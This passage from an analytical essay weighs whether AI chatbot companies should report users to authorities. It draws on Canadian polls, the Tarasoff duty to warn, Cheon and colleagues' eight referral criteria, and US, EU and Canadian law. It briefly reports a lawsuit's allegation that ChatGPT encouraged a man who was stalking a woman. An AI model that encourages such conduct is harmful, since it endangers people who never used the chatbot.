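The best available poll on a duty to report comes from Canada. The Angus Reid Institute surveyed 4,005 adults online from 11 to 17 March 2026 for *Banning children under 16 from social media platforms widely supported by parents* (2026). It asked whether companies like OpenAI should be legally required to tell Canadian authorities when someone uses a chatbot to discuss "illegal, or potentially illegal, topics".

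| Group | Yes, even if potentially illegal | Yes, if illegal | No | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 32% | 45% | 9% | 15% |
| Men aged 18–34 | 17% | 47% | 14% | 21% |
| Men aged 35–54 | 21% | 46% | 19% | 14% |
| Men aged 55 and over | 43% | 40% | 7% | 10% |
| Women aged 18–34 | 25% | 51% | 5% | 19% |
| Women aged 35–54 | 29% | 47% | 6% | 18% |
| Women aged 55 and over | 46% | 41% | 2% | 11% |

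Support for the broadest reporting duty varied much more by age than by sex. Men over 55 were more than twice as likely as men under 35 to choose it. Older people tend to use chatbots less, so the duty would affect them less, and young men may suspect that reviewers would scrutinize people like them most. An American experiment about a surveillance platform that could identify protesters found a similar age gap.

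According to the institute's summary, three quarters of Canadians want AI companies to report users who break the law. That figure adds the first two columns together, and the question was much vaguer than the summary suggests. Discussing an illegal topic is usually legal, and "potentially illegal" could cover someone who asks whether he may record a phone call. Read literally, the broadest option would have companies send the police a large share of all conversations about drugs, tax or copyright, but the third of Canadians who chose it were probably thinking of mass shootings.

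By contrast, the second option, a duty to report only illegal activity, might not have covered the Tumbler Ridge account, because a person who writes at length about gun violence without threatening anyone may not be committing a crime. The 45% who chose this option may not have realised that. No option mentioned violence or imminence, the two main conditions in OpenAI's own rule. People who wanted companies to report planned killings and nothing else had no accurate answer to choose, and neither did people who think companies should be allowed, but not required, to call the police.

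Timing probably increased support. The interviews began 29 days after the shooting, and the question referred to "situations like this". Respondents had a recent example of a report that OpenAI should perhaps have made, while the Florida arrest was still six months away. American support for anti-terrorism measures rose after attacks and later fell again, so support for reporting may also fall. The institute could check by repeating the question. Even so soon after eight deaths, only a third of Canadians polled chose the broadest duty, and only 9% wanted no duty at all.

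A second Canadian survey provides weaker evidence. *The vast majority of you think AI chatbot firms should report suspected* (El Shennawy, 2026) reported in April that 77% of respondents supported requiring chatbot companies to report suspected imminent violence, while 10% were opposed and 13% were unsure. The respondents were subscribers to The Logic, a Canadian business and technology publication, who chose to answer its survey, so they don't represent Canadians as a whole. Angus Reid's first two columns also add up to 77%, but this is a coincidence and doesn't confirm the result.

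The subscribers did get a better question, since it named the harm. Fewer than 1% of them greatly trusted technology companies to protect their personal information. Their comments also show worries among people who support a duty to report. One was uneasy about letting the companies decide what counts as a suspected threat, and another doubted that the government could handle all the reports. Many subscribers therefore wanted companies they distrusted to pass information to authorities that might not cope with it. This can be consistent if they considered the alternative worse.

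The American surveys by Pew and YouGov asked about police requests for data, so they don't show what people think of referrals.

### Tarasoff and the duty to warn

Supporters of a duty to report can cite a legal rule about therapists. In 1969 a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. Two months later he killed her. Her parents sued, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) California's supreme court held that a therapist whose patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Many other states later adopted a similar duty or allowed therapists to warn.

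The argument for extending this rule to AI companies compares them with therapists. A therapist owes patients confidentiality, which is valuable because it lets them speak freely, but the court decided that another person's life can matter more. An AI company owes its users no professional secrecy, so it seems to have less excuse than a therapist for staying silent after reading the same words. Cheon and colleagues describe a 2026 proposal by the legal scholar Anat Lior that courts could impose a narrow duty of this kind on AI companies, case by case.

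The psychologist treating Tarasoff's killer had asked campus police to detain him. The officers questioned him and let him go because he seemed rational, but nobody warned Tarasoff. The precedent therefore supports warning the person in danger at least as much as it supports calling the police.

In a lawsuit against OpenAI, a woman using the name Jane Doe alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a man who was stalking her. According to Hoodline (2026), her complaint says that OpenAI deactivated his account in August 2025, that human reviewers restored it, and that the company didn't warn the people named in his chats even after she sent it a formal notice of abuse. The complaint adds that police arrested him in January 2026 on four felony counts. Futurism's *Stalker's Best Friend* reports that the state later released him because of a procedural mistake, and that she wants his transcripts to protect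 herself. No court has ruled on her allegations yet, but they illustrate how keeping chats private can harm people who never used the chatbot.

Warning potential victims would often be difficult. When the dismissed man in the earlier example writes about his old manager, OpenAI may not know who she is. If it finds out and calls her, and the man turns out to be writing a novel, she will still be afraid of him and may tell all his former colleagues.

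A therapist is also better placed to avoid such mistakes, because she has usually met the patient several times and can ask him what he meant. The reviewer has only text, often from someone who will never know that anybody read it. More importantly, the *Tarasoff* duty applies to what a therapist learns while treating people who came to her. She doesn't have to search a billion conversations, where most of the suspects may be innocent even after human review. If a duty applied only to threats a company knows about, the company could reduce its legal risk by scanning less. Requiring companies to scan would prevent that, but it would make mass monitoring compulsory.

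Some evidence suggests that the duty backfires even for therapists. In 2014, the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn about dangerous patients raised homicides by about 5%. Patients may have kept violent thoughts to themselves, or therapists may have avoided treating such patients. The estimate is uncertain because states that passed these laws could have differed in other ways that affected their homicide rates. If the effect is real, it matters for chatbots, because some people who confide in them have nobody else to tell.

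A legal duty would also push companies to report when in doubt, as it has with banks, and some reports would be based on lies. Futurism asked in 2025 how OpenAI would deal with "swatters", who try to get armed police sent to somebody else's home. Someone could open an account in an enemy's name and type a few threats, and the chatbot company would report the enemy to the police.

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, goes further and questions whether privacy should be traded for safety at all. In 2024 she opposed the EU's message-scanning plans, arguing that a company can't scan encrypted messages without undermining the encryption that protects everyone. Signal can't read its users' messages by design, so it never has to decide whom to report. This also means that crime almost certainly happens on Signal without the company's knowledge, as the Centre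 for Media, Technology and Democracy acknowledges in the introduction to its interview with her.

Her position is consistent, but it is harder to apply to chatbots because most providers can read conversations whether or not they scan them. An argument against building the ability to read conversations is no longer a reason to do nothing once a company's staff have read a plan to attack a school. It is still a good reason to be careful about making companies read more.

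Owen and Hayes object to a duty to report for a different reason. They want Canada to regulate chatbots, and they criticize the handling of Tumbler Ridge because an American company made the decision alone and no Canadian regulator could examine it. But they warn that a law centred on reporting would raise concerns about privacy and constitutional rights while neglecting the design of the product. A safer chatbot might stop discussing gun violence with a troubled teenager long before anyone needed to consider calling the police.

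### Eight criteria for a justified referral

Cheon and colleagues have made the most detailed proposal for when a company is justified in referring a user to the police, with eight criteria. They compared three sets of American rules that allow someone to break a confidence to prevent harm: the federal health privacy law, the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act, and California's rules for psychotherapists. They generally treat a criterion as required if all three sets of rules include it, as they do with serious harm. Other criteria are "presumptive", meaning they must be met unless a narrow exception announced in advance applies, or "recommended", meaning they give users extra protection.

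| Criterion | Strength | What the six companies' documents state |
|---|---|---|
| The harm would be serious and physical | Required | Only OpenAI limits referrals to this |
| The harm is imminent | Presumptive | Only OpenAI limits referrals to this |
| An identifiable person, place or group is at risk | Presumptive | No company requires it |
| A human decides from facts in the chat, using factors published in advance | Required | Only OpenAI says that humans decide, and no company publishes the factors |
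| The report goes to someone suited to the risk, and self-harm doesn't go to the police | Recommended | Only OpenAI keeps self-harm cases from the police |
| The company shares only what is necessary | Required | Only Microsoft says it limits the amount |
| The state separately controls the use of the chat to punish the user | Recommended, for the state | Not assessed |
| The company publishes its procedure, and tells the user after the danger has passed | Required, then recommended | Only OpenAI describes its procedure and criteria, and no company promises to tell the user |

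Cheon and colleagues depart furthest from existing rules on imminence. All three sets of rules require it in some form, but they would allow an exception when a conversation shows concrete preparations, such as buying a weapon or scouting a location, and a human has confirmed that the person intends to attack and realistically could. They added the exception because someone planning an attack may never mention a date. The exception would cover some cases like Tumbler Ridge, but whether it covers Tumbler Ridge itself depends on what the user wrote.

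The researchers proposed these criteria without surveying anyone. The public might well care less than the researchers do about whether the target is identifiable, and more about whether the police will arrive armed. A factorial vignette study that varied the eight criteria could show which of them matter to the public.

The findings about the companies also depend on how one reads their documents. OpenAI's safety notice of April 2026 limits referrals to imminent and credible risks to others, but its privacy policy of September 2026 still allows it to share data with governments to protect its rights and property, among other purposes. Cheon and colleagues let the specific notice override the general policy. If the general policy prevails, no company has narrowed its referrals, and none of the companies says which of its documents prevails. The three evaluators, who also co-wrote the study,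 all agreed on 41 of the 48 judgments, which is fairly good but shows only that they applied their rules consistently.

Taken literally, the proposal is too strict in requiring companies to publish the deciding factors in advance. None of the six companies has done so, which would mean that none can currently justify any referral, even one that stops a bombing the next morning. Hardly anyone would accept this. The requirement makes more sense as a test of a company's policy. A company that has kept its factors secret has treated its users unfairly, but it should still report the planned bombing to the police.

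The seventh criterion fits the Florida case best. Cheon and colleagues would require a judge's approval before a referred chat is used to punish the user for the chat itself. They borrow the idea from a federal law that bars prosecutors from using addiction treatment records against a patient without the patient's consent or a court order. The judge could ask whether the referral was justified and whether the user had done anything beyond writing, such as preparing an attack. In Florida, the deputies could still have gone to the woman's home and checked for the gun, but the felony charge would have needed a judge's approval. Ordinary procedures would apply if the police found evidence of another crime.

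Such a rule might also make referrals easier for users to accept, since a report would be less likely to give someone a criminal record for private writing. Critics could object that threatening online to shoot police officers is already a crime, and that typing the same threat into a chatbot should be treated no differently. The reply is that a post is meant for other people, who may be frightened by it, while a threat that only software receives frightens nobody until the company passes it on.

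### What the law requires

Federal law in the United States permits AI companies to report threats of violence but doesn't require them to. The Stored Communications Act lets a provider give the authorities a user's messages if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. Congress passed the act in 1986, and whether it covers chatbots is unsettled. If it does, a company that shares a threat its own staff don't believe would need another exception, such as the user's consent or the protection of the company's property. The main federal duty to report without being asked concerns child sexual abuse material.

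California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including directing them to crisis services. It doesn't require them to give anyone the user's name.

EU law comes closer to a general duty. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to inform the police promptly if it becomes aware of information suggesting that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened or is likely to happen. It is unclear whether a private chat with a chatbot counts as hosting, for much the same reasons that it is unclear how the rest of the act applies to ChatGPT.

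Canada has no online harms law, and Owen and Hayes call it the only G7 country without one. The government introduced Bill C-63 in 2024, but it never passed. After Tumbler Ridge, the government reconvened an expert panel to advise on a new version. In April 2026, El Shennawy reported that the government might use the new bill to require AI companies to report suspected imminent violence.

Canadian privacy law already lets a company disclose personal data without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. The company must then notify the person whose data it disclosed, in writing and without delay. A separate exception for suspected crimes has no such requirement, so a company can avoid telling the user by relying on that exception. If Parliament creates a duty to report, it will also have to decide whether users have a right to know that they were reported.
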